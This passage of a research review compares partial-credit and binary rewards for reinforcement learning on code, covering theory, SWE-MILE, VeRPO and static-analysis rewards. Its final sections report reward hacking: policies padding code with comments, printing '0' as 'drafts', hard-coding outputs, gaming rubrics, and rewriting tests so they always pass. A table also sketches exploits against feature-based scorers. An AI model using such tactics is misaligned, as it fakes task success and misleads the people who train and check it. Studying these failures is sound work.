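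The first count is fairly solid. When the team varied the judge's instructions and tried GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the share stayed between 29% and 37%. The second count is less solid, ranging from 21.5% to 57.5%, and GPT-5.4 with the original instructions found 90 such tasks instead of 225. A single attempt of each kind in a group of 16 is also enough to count as a conflict. Pass rate may still be useful, since in nearly two thirds of the 318 tasks the best fixable attempt passed at least as many tests as the best dead end.

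### Why partial credit can stall training

The pass-rate study blames a poor measure of progress. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that partial credit can hold a policy back even when the measure is accurate. They analyse a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs for one task. The policy gives each output a number, called a logit, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. If the outputs have nothing in common, training changes each logit at the following rate:

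rate of change = probability of the output × advantage of the output.

A common output with a middling reward can therefore gain ground faster than a rare output with the top reward. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the advantages of the best and mediocre outputs are 1.62 and 1.42. Each output's logit grows at a rate given by its advantage times its probability, which is 0.016 for the best output and 0.284 for the mediocre one, more than 17 times as fast.

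As the mediocre output comes to dominate, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the mediocre output's advantage shrinks towards zero. By then the best output has become even rarer, so its logit hardly moves either, and training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay has no upper limit. If the best output starts with a small probability p, the time needed to reach it grows at least in proportion to p^(−14/13). If the mediocre output gets the lowest reward instead, the time grows at most in proportion to 1/p. Giving a half-right answer the lowest reward can therefore speed up training, even though it is in one sense an error.

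This result depends on how similar the outputs are. If the mediocre and the best output share features, making one more likely also makes the other more likely, so the policy need not get stuck on the mediocre one. If their features are opposed, the policy may never reach the best output. In the programming example, A shares nearly all its code with a correct program, so rewarding A should help. C uses another method, and D shares almost nothing with a correct program beyond its first line.

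Shang and colleagues tested the idea on instruction following rather than code. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other, a binary reward, gave 1 only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the model could learn only that one with partial credit but both with the binary reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

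Once every response meets the easier constraint, partial credit gives rewards of 0.5 and 1, which GRPO normalises to the same advantages as the 0 and 1 of an all-or-nothing reward. The harm from partial credit therefore probably happens earlier, while responses that meet only the easier constraint crowd out those that meet both.

Tests for code are seldom equally hard. Ordinary inputs are easy, while unusual or very large ones are included to catch programs that handle only the ordinary case. Partial credit did worst in a similar setting, although a program's tests depend on each other far more than two separate instructions do.

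Partial credit can still help when the policy almost never produces a fully correct output. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a policy did better with partial credit first and binary reward afterwards than with binary reward from the start. The same sequence brought no gain in the Nanjing study, perhaps because the policy could already solve most training problems. The rule is not exact, however. In some of Shang and colleagues' runs, the model quickly learned two constraints of very unequal difficulty with partial credit but failed to learn them with binary reward.

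### How much of the argument applies to learned scorers

Supporters of dense rewards can reply that pass rate only counts tests and is not a learned scorer.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives a reason to take this reply seriously. Under the paper's six-step reward, a program earns one sixth for passing all tests with inputs of up to 100 items, another sixth for each tenfold increase up to a million, and the last sixth for passing every test. Training on this reward produced about the same balance between correctness and speed as training on the corresponding binary rewards. The paper explains that the graded reward is an average of pass-or-fail rewards, so it rearranges test results without adding information. This calculation concerns the best policy under each reward, not the path GRPO takes to reach it. A learned scorer can add information that the tests don't contain, because it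 reads the code.

If a scorer gave the four attempts 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, their GRPO advantages would be about +1.23, +0.31, 0 and −1.54. The update would then favour the program that lacks an import and penalise the empty one, which pass-rate reward failed to do.

The Nanjing study used something close to such a scorer, since its judge separated fixable attempts from dead ends. But the judge had a correct program for comparison, and switching to a different judge cut the number of conflicts by more than half, so even strong models disagree about which failures are nearly right. Li and colleagues also did not train a policy on the judge's labels. Their finding that pass rate misranks failed programs therefore doesn't establish how often any other scorer makes the same kind of mistake, which has to be measured for each one.

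The theory applies more directly to learned reward models, because it covers any middling reward, whatever its source. If most of a policy's attempts resemble C and correct programs are rare, a score of 0.5 for C can slow training even if 0.5 is a fair grade. A scorer can reduce this risk by giving credit mainly to programs that take the same approach as a correct one. GRPO also enlarges small differences between learned rewards. DeepSeek-AI's objection about reward hacking applies too, since it was originally about learned models.

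The Nanjing study's training results do not carry over directly to learned reward models. Dai and colleagues' PRM and Yao and colleagues' rubric scores both brought small gains over test-based rewards. Dai and colleagues used PPO, which has a value function, while the Nanjing study covers only algorithms without one. Its tasks were contest-style Python problems, and Li and colleagues leave software agents to future work. Even for rewards computed from tests alone, the evidence is mixed, since VeRPO, another method that gives credit for passing some of the tests, produced the opposite result.

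## The view that partial credit should be measured by running or analysing the code

Pass rate misranks many failed programs, and learned scorers also make errors. A middle position is to keep intermediate rewards but take them only from compilers, tests and static analysers (which inspect code without running it). Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-MILE* that a software agent's run already produces good evidence of progress, because tests start or stop passing as the agent edits the code. A learned scorer's grade need not correspond to any change in what the program does. The difficulty is turning the test evidence into a reward that doesn't reinforce the wrong behaviour.

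### Paying for changes in progress

If an agent receives a reward after every action equal to the share of tests that currently pass, it can increase its total reward just by taking more actions. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the rewards repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward and described a safe form, potential-based shaping. A potential, Φ, assigns a number to every state of the task, such as the share of tests passed. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the task's own reward plus

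γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the potential. They also proved a converse: any other kind of extra reward for steps may make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the task.

The proof rests on cancellation, which mathematicians call telescoping. With γ = 1, the extra rewards for three steps add up to

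(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the first and last potentials. Suppose two agents start from attempt B in the earlier example, which passes 5 of the 10 tests. Both remove duplicates from the list, which raises the number of passing tests to 8. One agent then stops, while the other undoes the change and makes it again.

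| Rule for the extra reward | Change, then stop | Change, undo, change again |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passing after each action | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Increases only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Increases and decreases (γ = 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under the last rule, breaking the code subtracts exactly as much reward as repairing it adds, so doing both gains nothing. With a discount, the total shaping reward over T steps is γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the task never ends and the potential stays within bounds, the first term shrinks to zero. Every policy then gets the same total from a given start, so the shaping cannot change how policies rank. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that single steps in a loop can still bring a positive reward even though the total is fixed.

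### Why the final potential matters

Coding tasks end, so the potential of the last state remains in the total reward. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting potential is 0 and γ is 1, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the ending with no true reward gets a much higher total.

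The usual remedy is to give every final state a potential of zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract the final state's potential. Any nonzero final potential would therefore remain in the total reward.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of this remedy. If the only true reward is for reaching the goal, all attempts that miss it get the same total. In the example above, an agent that submits with 8 tests passing and one that submits with 5 both get 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. GRPO therefore again makes no update when it compares the totals of a group of failed attempts. The guarantee removes the differences between failed attempts that partial credit is meant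 to supply. The paper gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

Potential-based shaping can still help an algorithm that assigns credit to each step separately, as PPO does. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 proof that, for simple learners that store a value for every state and action, such shaping has the same effect as starting those values at Φ. Dai and colleagues' results fit this, since starting PPO's value function from their PRM helped about as much as using the PRM's scores as rewards. But the proof does not cover neural networks in general, and the shaping theorem concerns which policies are best, not how quickly or steadily training reaches them.

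### How SWE-MILE measures progress

Cui and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tencent, base their rewards for software agents on two potentials. One, the navigation potential, measures how much of the relevant code the agent has seen. Each relevant file scores 0 if the agent has not come across it, 0.2 if its path has appeared in search results, and 1 if the agent has read its contents. The potential is the average of these scores. Each file keeps its highest score, so the agent gets no reward for reopening it. The list of relevant files comes from the training data or from the correct patch.

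The verification potential measures the state of the tests:

share of fail-to-pass tests repaired − 0.1 if any pass-to-pass test is broken − 0.5 × share of pass-to-pass tests broken.

If the agent has repaired two of four failing tests and broken two of 100 working ones, the potential is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.39. The fixed penalty of 0.1 matters because a repository often has many more working tests than failing ones, so breaking a single working test would otherwise barely lower the potential.

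The total potential is 0.05 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, and the reward for each action is the change it causes in that total. Reading the only relevant file therefore gives a reward of 0.05, and an edit that repairs everything gives 0.2.

SWE-MILE tracks which tests pass during a run by keeping a second copy of the repository in a parallel sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Whenever an action changes the repository, the system repeats that action in the copy and runs the tests there while the agent continues working. Across 9,600 training runs, the agent spent an average of 327 seconds generating text, and waiting for the last test results added about two seconds.

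An edit usually depends on earlier searching and reading, so SWE-MILE also passes some credit backwards:

credit of an action = its own change in potential + 0.2 × (0.9 × change at the next action + 0.9² × change at the one after, and so on).

An action with a badly formatted tool call also loses 0.25. SWE-MILE uses RLOO to compute the run's advantage from the final test result, then adds each action's credit to it, so each action has its own advantage.

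For repair tasks, SWE-MILE leaves out every group in which all runs pass or all fail, and may try the task again later. Partial credit therefore improves learning only from groups with both passes and failures, where binary reward would already produce an update.

### Where SWE-MILE departs from the theorem

Cui and colleagues took their inspiration from the 1999 theorem, but the guarantee doesn't cover their method, for two reasons.

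The backward credit is one of them. In the theorem, an agent judges an action by the sum of all the rewards that follow, so a later repair can cancel an earlier break. SWE-MILE counts an action's own effect in full but later effects at less than a fifth. Suppose an agent has to restructure some code, which breaks tests and lowers the potential by x, and it restores the potential two actions later. The action that broke the tests gets −x + 0.2 × 0.81x, or about −0.84x. This discourages deliberately breaking and repairing code, but it also discourages restructuring that a good solution may need.

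The other reason is that SWE-MILE doesn't reset the final potential to zero when the agent submits. Leaving aside file credit and backward credit, a policy that always repairs nine of ten failing tests but never solves the task earns an average of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A policy that solves the task one time in ten and otherwise changes nothing earns an average of 0.1 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.12. The first policy therefore earns more, although the second would earn more if only the final tests counted. This reversal happens only if the second policy's success rate is below 15%, but the limit would be 45% with a weight of 1 instead of 0.2. The filter on groups offers some protection, since a task that no run solves contributes nothing.

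The method departs further from the theorem on a second kind of task, writing a whole repository from a specification. The potential is the number of passing tests, and SWE-MILE caps the change from one action at a gain of 3 or a loss of 6. With the weight of 0.1 used for these tasks, an agent that broke 12 tests in one action and restored them three at a time would lose 0.6 and gain 1.2. The cap therefore makes it possible to earn reward by breaking and restoring tests, which rewarding differences in potential was supposed to prevent. Cui and colleagues report no agent that did this.

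### SWE-MILE's results

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 Python repair tasks and compared their method with their own re-implementations of several others. One was SWE-TRACE, Han and colleagues' rubric method, for which the untrained Qwen3.8-27B wrote the rubrics and judged the runs. Two others, GiGPO and GraphGPO, use no partial reward; they match steps from different runs that reached the same state and compare what happened afterwards. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over four attempts at each task.

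| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per task (Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| GRPO, final tests only | 58.2 | 33.9 | 113.5 |
| GiGPO | 58.4 | 34.7 | 93.5 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9 | 35.1 | 91.4 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5 | 36.6 | 117.3 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 39.3 | 81.8 |

SWE-MILE beat GRPO by 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and the rubric method by 3.3. It also avoided the longer runs that training with GRPO and SWE-TRACE produced. On whole-repository tasks with a larger model, it scored 33.1 on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 28.0 for GRPO and 30.9 for SWE-TRACE.

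The comparison with SWE-TRACE doesn't show that measured credit is better than learned credit in general, because SWE-TRACE also differs in giving one grade to a whole run, while SWE-MILE credits every action. In this experiment, GiGPO and GraphGPO also used test results from the parallel sandbox to decide which states matched, yet both scored below the rubric method. Intermediate test results are evidently not enough, and how the algorithm uses them also matters. *DiDPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes matching further by comparing the results of runs that contain similar pieces of edited code, again without partial rewards.

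Removing parts of SWE-MILE gives a cleaner test.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.8 | 39.3 |
| Without navigation potential | 62.0 | 38.0 |
| Without backward credit | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| Without verification potential | 60.7 | 35.8 |
| Without either potential | 59.4 | 34.7 |

Together, the two potentials add 4.4 and 4.6 points to the two scores, and the tests contribute more than the files. The backward credit violates the theorem's conditions but still improves both scores, so a method can work better in practice even when the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

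Cui and colleagues found that scores first rose and then fell as they increased the weight of either potential, and that large weights on the tests lowered scores the most. They suggest that a strong signal suppresses exploration. The cause could also be the reversal in the earlier calculation, where partial progress outweighs a small chance of success.

There is also some evidence that training was steadier with the verification potential. Late in training, two measures of how far and how erratically the policy was changing rose noticeably in the runs without it but stayed fairly level in the runs with it. All of these results come from one reported score per method. Cui and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every five training steps and reported the best score, which makes every score somewhat too high and adds chance variation to the differences between methods.

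### Weighting the tests: VeRPO

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same view to single programs. They observe that most tests are easy. On 53% of the problems in TACO, Qwen3-8B passed over 90% of the tests more than 80% of the time before training. Because easy tests are so numerous, they dominate the pass rate, and a program can beat the group average by passing a few more of them without making progress on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias.

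Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

e^(−2 × test's pass rate) / number of tests with a similar pass rate,

where the pass rate is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, and the count is a smoothed one. The numerator gives hard tests more weight. The denominator stops a large block of equally easy tests from outweighing a few hard ones.

In an example from the paper, a problem has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard tests, which only 20% pass. Program P passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program Q passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

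| Reward | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Higher weight for hard tests only | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| VeRPO | 0.135 | 0.41 |

Only VeRPO puts Q ahead. It also keeps the binary reward, computes an advantage from each reward, and adds the two advantages without dividing by the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems in two settings. With one attempt per problem, VeRPO averaged 1.26 points higher than GRPO with a binary reward across six benchmarks. With up to four attempts, where the policy sees the test results after each one, the lead was 3.12 points. The largest gain was on problems from the contest site Codeforces, where the score rose from 31.61 to 40.44. The share of groups that produced no update fell from 60–70% to under 25% for most of training. The weighting took less than 0.02% of training time.

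They also tried a learned scorer, the seven-billion-parameter AceCodeRM, as the source of dense rewards. Models trained with it averaged 2.18 points less than those trained with VeRPO when given one attempt per problem. The pass rate with four attempts collapsed after about 190 training steps, while VeRPO and GRPO remained stable. This was one scorer in one reported run, but it is a direct case of a learned dense reward making training less stable.

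### Why VeRPO gained where pass rate did not

Li and colleagues found that pass-rate reward gave no final gain, which seems to contradict these results. VeRPO's ablations resolve much of the conflict. The scores below are for up to four attempts per problem.

| Reward | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, binary | 91.23 | 60.91 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Pass rate alone | 91.69 | 59.45 | 29.64 | 29.41 |
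| VeRPO without partial credit | 91.58 | 61.58 | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| The same, plus pass rate | 92.14 | 61.23 | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| The same, plus higher weight for hard tests | 91.31 | 60.00 | 30.57 | 35.11 |
| VeRPO, complete | 93.14 | 62.52 | 33.07 | 40.44 |

HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more tests, and BigCodeBench is a set of Python tasks that rely on many libraries. Scores fell on three of these four benchmarks when pass rate replaced the binary reward. Giving hard tests extra weight also did little good, as in Li and colleagues' study. The two studies agree on the rewards that both tested.

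The third row is the fairest baseline for judging partial credit. It beats GRPO by about 3 points on Codeforces, probably because VeRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and gives a higher reward for succeeding in fewer attempts. Adding partial credit with the full weighting to this baseline gains another 5.8 points, for a total of 8.8 over GRPO, while adding plain pass rate gains only 1.1.

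The number of attempts the policy gets at each problem also matters. With several attempts, VeRPO can reward an early program for its own test results, even if the policy only succeeds later. Li and colleagues allowed only one attempt, so they had no intermediate programs to reward. In that setting, VeRPO's average lead was small enough that a second training run might change it.

VeRPO doesn't address their main objection, that many failed programs with high pass rates are dead ends. No weighting of the tests can separate attempts A and D in the second-largest example either, because both pass the same two tests.

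### Five rewards on four models

Static analysis could in principle separate A from D, because it can detect A's missing import. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, tested how far such checks can replace running the code. They compared five rewards:

- format: the answer contains code that a program can extract
- syntax: the code parses
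- static checking: the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely errors and poor style in Python, divided by 10
- similarity: resemblance to a reference solution
- execution: the pass rate

They trained four models of seven or eight billion parameters with GRPO on 1,438 hard problems. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write code from left to right, like most language models. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a blank sequence and fill in tokens over many passes. The table shows each model's average score on HumanEval, MBPP, their extended versions and LiveCodeBench.

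| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.1 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Format | 70.4 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 56.6 |
| Syntax | 71.4 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 |
| Similarity | 69.9 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| Static checking | 70.0 | 71.2 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| Execution | 72.6 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 59.4 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to execution, since it did better on three of the four models. But the difference on Seed-Coder is only 0.1 points, and static checking left Qwen2.5-Coder worse than before training, so most of the evidence for it comes from the two diffusion models. Each figure also comes from a single random seed, and the comparison doesn't include a binary reward, so we can't tell from it whether partial credit helped.

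Static checking more clearly saves time. For the two left-to-right models, training with static checking took about as long as training with the simplest checks, while training with execution took about twice as long. For the diffusion models, which take much longer to generate code, the choice of reward made almost no difference to training time.

The difficulty of the training problems also affects the comparison. On easy problems, Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 72.2 with static checking and 71.9 with execution. On medium ones, it averaged 69.9 and 72.3. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that clean-looking code is more likely to be wrong on harder problems.

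They also combined the rewards in two ways. One was to add them up. The other was a staged schedule that began with format, moved on to syntax and static checking, and ended with execution, advancing when the recent average reward passed a threshold. For the same four rewards and a threshold of 0.8, the averages were:

| Model | Added together | Staged | Best single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.1 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
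| DiffuCoder | 50.0 | 54.0 | 55.5 |

Staging the rewards worked better than adding them, especially for DiffuCoder, where adding them did serious harm. But staging did not beat the best single reward for either model. It may still save time, because the early stages don't run any code.

### Parses, runs, prints, passes

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) put the stages into a single scale instead of a schedule. They had noticed that about a quarter of failures in their benchmark runs came from programs that printed nothing, often because they computed an answer but never displayed it.

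| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Also runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Also prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

The total reward also includes a score from a security checker. Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model and evaluated it on 20 problems. The best version produced code that parsed on 60% of them, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one problem. The parsing rate fell to 15% and 25% for the other two versions. Sijwali and Saha call this a pilot study and leave a comparison with binary reward to future work.

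A graded scale like this can easily give most of the reward to a program that does not solve the task. Here, a program that prints any text earns 0.6, and solving the task adds only 0.4.

### Where there is nothing to measure

Measuring partial credit requires something that can be tested partway through an attempt. A half-written function usually can't run, so Dai and colleagues had the policy finish each prefix before testing it. A software agent's repository is easier to test, but the signal is still sparse. In SWE-MILE's training, the average attempt had 47 turns and only about four test runs. The verification potential could therefore change on fewer than one turn in ten, and credit for the other turns had to come from navigation and backward credit.

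Running tests can also take a lot of time and computing power. In the whole-repository tasks, one test run took about five minutes, and the tests for an average attempt took more than four times as long in total as the agent's own work. SWE-MILE avoided much of the delay by running several sandboxes at once, but it still needed enough processors to run them. The approach also needs an environment in which repeating the same actions gives the same result, and a separate program for each language to read the test results.

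Where tests exist, they can be wrong, and rewarding every step by its effect on a faulty test introduces the error into rewards throughout the run. Cui and colleagues add that their potential treats all tests of one kind as equally important, so repairing a central function may count no more than repairing a minor one.

Other qualities have no test. Pylint can count long lines and unused variables, but it can't determine whether the next programmer will understand the code. A tool that runs the code can't establish whether an agent diagnosed a bug correctly before editing. SWE-MILE rewards an agent for opening the right file but not for drawing the right conclusion from it. Yao and colleagues found that this conclusion often decides the result. Credit for it has to come from a judge that reads the agent's reasoning, or from the final result.

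## Whether models learn to collect partial credit without solving the task

Supporters of binary reward predict that a policy will learn to collect partial credit without getting closer to a working program. Several teams have seen this happen, on code and on other tasks, though few measured how much harm it did. Policies can exploit loopholes in binary rewards too, and some evidence suggests that a lack of partial credit can make this worse.

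### Padding a program with lines and comments

Dai and colleagues found that the policy could collect partial credit without solving the task when they used their PRM's line scores, which run from about −1 to +1, as a dense reward. The policy originally received the test result plus a weighted sum of these scores. The weight is 0.25 for programs that fail the tests and only 0.025 for programs that pass, which limits the PRM's influence once the policy has found a correct solution.

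If the line scores are simply added up, every extra line with a positive score raises the reward. A failing program with 20 lines that score 0.5 on average would earn 0.25 × 20 × 0.5 = 2.5, more than twice the reward of 1 for passing every test. Dai and colleagues therefore divided each score by the number of lines, so that the policy receives the average. A failing program can then earn at most 0.25, while a passing one earns at least 0.975.

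The policy can still raise the average score by adding lines that score above the average, and comments are easier to write than correct code. A comment can't break a program, so it gets the label +1 as long as the code before it can still lead to a correct solution. The five lines of the program from the labelling example have the labels +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1, which average 0.2. Adding ten comments after the first line would raise the average to 0.73 without changing what the program does. Dai and colleagues' second fix was to label comments 0 when training the PRM. The same ten comments would then lower the average to 0.07.

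By the same arithmetic, the policy still has a small incentive to add comments. In a program that goes wrong early, most lines score below zero, so comments that score 0 raise the average towards zero. With a weight of 0.25, the policy could gain at most 0.25 this way.

Dai and colleagues don't report how often the policy padded its programs or show a run without the two fixes, so the size of the problem is unknown. But their final policies solved slightly more problems than the baseline, which suggests the fixes were good enough for that experiment.

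### Draft programs that print "0"

The clearest case on code is *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025), a project that trains models to write less common programming languages. The team trained Qwen 3 4B with GRPO to solve contest problems in Lua. The standard reward was binary. In two further runs, a program also earned 0.2 if it finished without an error but gave a wrong answer.

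During these two runs, the average partial credit rose faster than the average full reward. When the team read samples of the policy's output, they often found answers that the policy had labelled a "draft", with programs that ignored the problem and, for instance, only printed "0". The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a fully correct program in one attempt.

| Reward | 105 held-out contest problems | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua |
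|---|---|---|
| Binary | 24.76 | 23.00 |
| With partial credit, first run | 13.33 | 18.57 |
| With partial credit, second run | 15.62 | 20.16 |

On the held-out contest problems, the policies trained with partial credit scored 9 to 11 points lower. The loss on LiveCodeBench is less certain, because two other binary-reward runs with the same settings scored 19.87 and 21.58. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues give no repeat scores for the held-out problems, but the gap is large and agrees with what they saw in the programs.

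The team also tried rewarding programs that passed only the example tests printed in the problem. The policy tended to hard-code the expected outputs and again label the result a draft. The team then abandoned partial credit and kept the binary reward.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a reward of 0.2 can matter even when a correct program earns 1. The project used groups of 32. Suppose one program in a group is correct, 15 run but give a wrong answer, and 16 crash.

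| Programs | Advantage with binary reward | Advantage with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | +5.57 | +4.72 |
| 15 run, wrong answer | −0.18 | +0.40 |
| 16 crash | −0.18 | −0.67 |

Partial credit changes the advantage of the 15 wrong programs from negative to positive. Their advantages add up to about 6.1, more than the correct program's 4.7. If a group had no correct program, and half of its programs ran while the other half crashed, each program that ran would get an advantage of +1, whether the partial reward was 0.2 or 0.02.

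### Satisfying a rubric without improving the answer

Rubrics give a policy more opportunities to collect partial credit without solving the task, because the grader can misjudge each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. Its tasks are all medical or scientific questions, none involving code, so it is only indirect evidence about rubrics for programs.

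The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. Three frontier models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades weren't used in training. Every 25 steps, the team calculated what share of the policy's newly gained credit on rubric criteria all three frontier models rejected.

| Questions | Weak grader, start of training | Weak grader, end | Stronger grader, throughout |
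|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Most of the credit the policy gained late in training was undeserved when the weak grader was used. The share was much lower with the stronger grader and didn't grow. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. A grader using a code rubric could make the same mistake, for example by giving full credit for "handles short lists and repeated maxima" to a program that only checks the length.

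The rubrics themselves caused a second problem, which a better grader did not solve. After the policy was trained on medical questions with the stronger grader, the three frontier models chose its answers over the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

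Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubric weight in their sample rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. A policy can meet such criteria by adding text, and few criteria penalised the errors that came with it. This explanation rests on correlations, and the team ran each setting only once. Rubrics for software agents may be less exposed to this problem if they also penalise useless checks and extra steps, as Han and colleagues' rubrics do.

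*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two kinds of fix. One drops a random selection of criteria at every training step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. The other, which *RubricArmor* proposes, repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts.

### Why the cheapest reward comes first

In all these cases, the policy moved towards the reward that was easiest to earn. For a reward to be easy to earn, the policy must already produce the rewarded behaviour fairly often, because training can only reinforce what appears in a batch. The behaviour should also work on many tasks. A correct program for one contest problem is useless for the next, but in the Lua runs a program that prints "0" earned 0.2 on almost any problem, so updates from thousands of problems pushed the policy in the same direction.

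Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly, again on non-coding tasks, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions and deliberately built a flaw into the grader. In each run, the grader added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout.

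The policy exploited the flaw in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training, so that the ordinary reward also reinforced it. How easily the model could produce the feature mattered after that. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the layout only 66% of the time. The layout was also the only feature that spread slowly once exploitation began. Six runs are a small sample, and only one feature was hard to produce, but the results fit the idea that policies learn to exploit easy rewards first.

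### Exploits for imports, signatures, edge cases and complexity

By the same reasoning, a policy might exploit a scorer that grades the four properties discussed earlier. The table illustrates possible exploits, none of which is a documented case.

| Property | Plausible exploit | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | Import every module the task might need and use none | Count an import only if the program uses it |
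| Signature | Write the required first line and return None | Treat the signature as a condition for other credit |
| Edge cases | Add branches for unusual inputs that return arbitrary values | Run the program on those inputs |
| Complexity | Return a constant immediately | Measure speed only on inputs with the right answer |

One worthless program could use all four. For the task of finding the second-largest value, it would import heapq, define the function correctly, include branches for short lists and repeated maxima, and return None in every case. It would pass the same two tests as attempt D. A scorer that checked only for these features would give it full marks, a higher score than any of the four attempts would get.

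*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* uses a frozen copy of the model to insert the progress messages, because an agent in training would have an incentive to print "loaded data" without loading anything. This may not fully prevent the trick, since the agent could still print such a message itself. But it would gain little, because each of the five stages adds only 0.1, while a program that fails completely gets −10 and a valid submission usually scores between −1 and 1.

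In the same project, training also favoured fast programs, although speed was not part of the reward. Programs that finished quickly returned their results sooner and so contributed more updates. On one text-classification task, the agent settled on a simple model that ran in under a second, even though slower methods did better. Weighting each update by the program's running time corrected this.

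### Full-pass rewards are gamed too

A binary reward gives nothing to programs that don't solve the task, provided the tests are sound and the policy can't change them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the policy can change the tests. The policy receives several numbers and a target, and has to combine all the numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals the target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, rewriting the test so that it always passes, or changing the target. A separate check against the original problem, not used in training, shows which answers are correct.

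The team used GRPO to train eight models with three to eight billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat and the other six improved at the real task. The team then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All these examples had passed the test, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating. Most of the models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems, two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated.

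Cheating tended to begin when the rate of honest solutions levelled off, and in some models it replaced honest solutions that the policy had already found. This is the same shift towards reward that is easier to earn, except that cheating earned the full reward instead of a fraction of it.

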